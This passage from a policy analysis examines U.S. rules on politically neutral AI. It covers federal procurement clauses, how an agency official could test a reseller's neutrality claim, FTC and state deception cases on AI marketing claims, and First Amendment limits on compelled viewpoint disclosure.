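This is a strong argument against making resellers guarantee the model, but a weaker one against making them disclose what they know. A reseller can state which model it uses, what its own system prompt contains and which documents the product searches. The coalition accepts that contractors can document their prompts and check samples of their products' answers. Contractors can also run a bias test without seeing the model's training data.

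A reseller may be able to reduce a slant that it didn't cause. In the study by Stray and colleagues, changing GPT-5.4's instructions, without retraining it, almost closed its gap in approval between liberals and conservatives. A prompt won't reduce every slant this much, but a reseller can't fully excuse a slant by saying it didn't train the model.

Vought anticipated part of the problem and told agencies to consider that intermediaries may have less information than developers. The coalition proposes that contractors be allowed to rely on documents developers have published, and be liable only for problems connected to their own choices. It also suggests that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of accepted companies. That would spare hundreds of resellers from asking for the same assurances, but the system would depend heavily on GSA's judgment of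 each developer.

### How an official could check a vendor's statement

Suppose a federal housing agency wants a public chatbot that explains rental assistance. A reseller offers one built on another company's model and describes it as politically neutral. The reseller submits the developer's system card, which reports that the model treated both sides equally in 95% of paired political prompts.

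The official first needs to find out whether that figure describes the product being sold. The developer may have tested an earlier version, without the reseller's system prompt or the agency documents that the chatbot will search. If so, the 95% is evidence about only one component of the product. The official could use the optional part of the OMB memo to request the reseller's prompt and a list of its other changes, then check the prompt for instructions about politics, sources and refusals.

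Next, the official could test the finished chatbot with new pairs of questions, such as one from a tenant who wants stronger eviction protections and one from a landlord who wants weaker ones. A 10% failure rate would be weak evidence against the claim in a test of 40 pairs, but much stronger evidence in a test of 200. If the true pass rate were 95%, four or more failures in 40 pairs would occur about 14% of the time, while 20 or more failures in 200 pairs would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

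Even the larger result wouldn't prove the developer's statement false, because the official used different questions and perhaps a different grader. It would, however, justify asking the reseller for an explanation. The official could also run the same questions on the developer's model without the reseller's additions. If the failures disappeared, the reseller's prompt or documents probably caused them; otherwise, the developer would be the more likely source. The coalition wants this evidence before a contractor has to pay for a problem.

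If the vendor had signed the Energy Department's clause, the official could then send a written notice of non-compliance and set a deadline for a plan to correct the fault. After that, the agency could withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure for future contract decisions or seek to terminate the contract. The clause also requires vendors to verify each year that their systems still comply. The official should use new questions for the retest, because a reseller could otherwise fix only the pairs that had failed.

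The check is least reliable for determining whether anyone meant to encode a partisan judgment. A partisan instruction in a system prompt is good evidence that someone did. But a developer can also shape a model through its choice of annotators or example answers, which the memo's minimum request doesn't cover in detail, so the lack of such an instruction is poor evidence that no one did. Tests can show that a model's answers lean to one side, but not whether this was intended.

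Another weak point is that neither the order nor the memo provides a scoring rule, so the official has to decide what equal treatment means for tenants and landlords. Two agencies could follow their instructions and still reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. The coalition asked GSA to refer to an established evaluation framework for this reason.

If an agency keeps its test questions secret, vendors can't train a model specifically to pass the test. But they also can't object to biased questions, and the public can't tell whether officials are testing for neutrality or for agreement with the administration. The agency could reduce these drawbacks by publishing its grading rules and old questions while keeping a new set private. It could also ask reviewers from both parties to approve the questions.

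Changes after purchase are even harder to detect. GSA's clause requires vendors to report within seven days a material change that materially increases bias, but a reseller may not know that the developer has updated the model. The coalition points out that contractors often learn of changes only from release notes. Even a vendor that knows about an update has to measure bias to know whether it has increased. An official who repeated a small test every week might notice a large change before the vendor reported it.

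Finally, the agency may not share what it learns. Under the first GSA draft, the government would keep vendors' confidential documents secret unless a specific law required disclosure. That may encourage companies to submit frank test results, but the tenant who uses the chatbot, the "end user" to whom the executive order refers, would not see them.

### When a claim of neutrality counts as deception

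Most people use models that they or their employers chose, and no federal contract protects these users. If a developer misdescribes a model to the public, the main federal remedy is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

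The FTC has applied these rules to claims about AI bias and accuracy. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, of advertising "zero gender or racial bias" without evidence to support the claim. The settlement barred the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it had competent and reliable tests to support them. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent tests found it was 53% accurate on general text. Workado had developed the detector for academic writing, so the dispute was partly about the difference between the writing it was tested on and the writing its customers would use it on.

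Both cases concerned questions with right answers, namely whether a face matched a photograph and whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Whether a model is politically neutral has no such right answer, so the outcome of a case would depend heavily on exactly what the company had promised.

| Claim by a developer | What an enforcer would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| "We want our model to be fair to everyone" | That the company didn't really have this aim |
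| "Our model has no political bias" | That users would take this as a factual claim, and that the company lacked evidence for it |
| "Our model treated both sides equally in 94% of 1,350 tests" | That the result was false, or that it described a different product |
| "We never instruct our model to favour a party" | That such an instruction existed |

More specific claims are easier to check, so companies have a perverse incentive to express good intentions rather than publish test scores that critics could disprove. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" is closer to an aim than a measurement. The company's promise not to slant its own products through system messages would be easier to enforce.

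A company can also mislead users by not disclosing whose interests its chatbot serves. Suppose a company that owns rental property offers a "housing advice" chatbot and secretly instructs it to favour landlords. Even without an explicit claim of neutrality, users would reasonably expect advice to be something other than advocacy for the company's own business. This would be a far stronger deception case than a slight lean that the developer never intended or noticed. The hidden financial interest would make the chatbot resemble an undisclosed advertisement.

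State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state consumer protection laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and advertised a very low rate of serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. The same remedy would suit a developer that advertised an even-handedness score without describing the test.

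A Missouri case shows how politicians could use the same laws for their own causes. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the answers might be consumer deception. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and the user had asked for one. A stronger case would compare a company's specific promise with a representative sample of its model's answers. Without such a comparison, an attorney general can treat any answer they dislike as fraud, and companies may adjust their models to avoid the expense of an investigation.

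### Whether a state can compel a viewpoint statement

Deception law applies once a company has made a claim or left a misleading impression. A state that required every developer to publish a viewpoint statement would be compelling speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

The most favourable precedent for such a law is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information. It held that a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. States can pass this test fairly easily. Laws that compel other kinds of speech usually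 face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule, and few survive it.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a law about viewpoints failed to qualify for the easier test. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. A federal trial judge treated the reports as factual disclosure and declined to block the law. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, disagreed, reasoning that a company can't describe its policy on hate speech in the state's categories without revealing an opinion on a contested subject, and that the reports went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail. California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce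 the reporting requirements.

A duty to label a model "liberal" or "conservative" would face much the same objection. The state would choose the categories, and the developer would have to place its product in one even if it rejected the scale. The same model could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States, so the label isn't a plain fact like the existence of court costs.

Other parts of a viewpoint disclosure are more likely to survive a legal challenge. The countries where annotators lived, the date of a test and the text of a system prompt are facts, though a company might call some of them trade secrets. Test results are harder to classify. "The model passed 369 of 400 pairs" is factual, but if the state chose the pairs and decided what counted as passing, the developer could argue that the state was forcing it to endorse the state's idea of neutrality. A law that let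 developers choose and describe their own test would be easier to defend, but would make results harder to compare.

xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, concerns the more factual end of this range. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to block the law while the case continued. That decision was about temporary relief, so it didn't finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

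The case is a useful guide to laws that would require developers to disclose the sources of a viewpoint, such as the make-up of a corpus. It is less useful for laws that would require them to describe the viewpoint itself. A state could require developers to disclose only the sources, and readers would then have to judge from those which way a model might lean.

Federal purchasing avoids much of this problem because companies can refuse to sell to the government. But the government's freedom to set terms as a buyer has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV. By analogy, an agency is in a strong legal position when it specifies how the chatbot it buys should answer, but it would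 be in a weaker one if it refused to buy from a developer because of the answers that the developer's separate consumer product gives the public.

### A federal disclosure standard

No federal statute requires developers in general to publish a model's viewpoint. The White House has taken more interest in limiting what states require. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes the OMB memo as running alongside White House efforts against state rules on AI bias. On the day Vought issued the memo, President Trump signed a second executive order, on a national policy framework for AI. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to disclose information. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal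 reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The same order directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state that makes a developer alter accurate answers is making it deceive its customers. This is plausible if a law requires a model to state something false, but much less so if the law only requires a developer to publish test results, which would leave the model's answers unchanged and tell customers more about them. Courts would still have to decide whether federal law displaces a particular state's rule, because an FTC policy statement doesn't bind them.

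A president can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted, and the FCC mainly regulates communications by wire and radio. A developer or state that opposed its standard could argue that a language model is neither kind of communication. Even if the FCC or Congress had the authority, a national requirement to describe a model's politics would face the same First Amendment objections as California's, because the amendment also binds the federal government.
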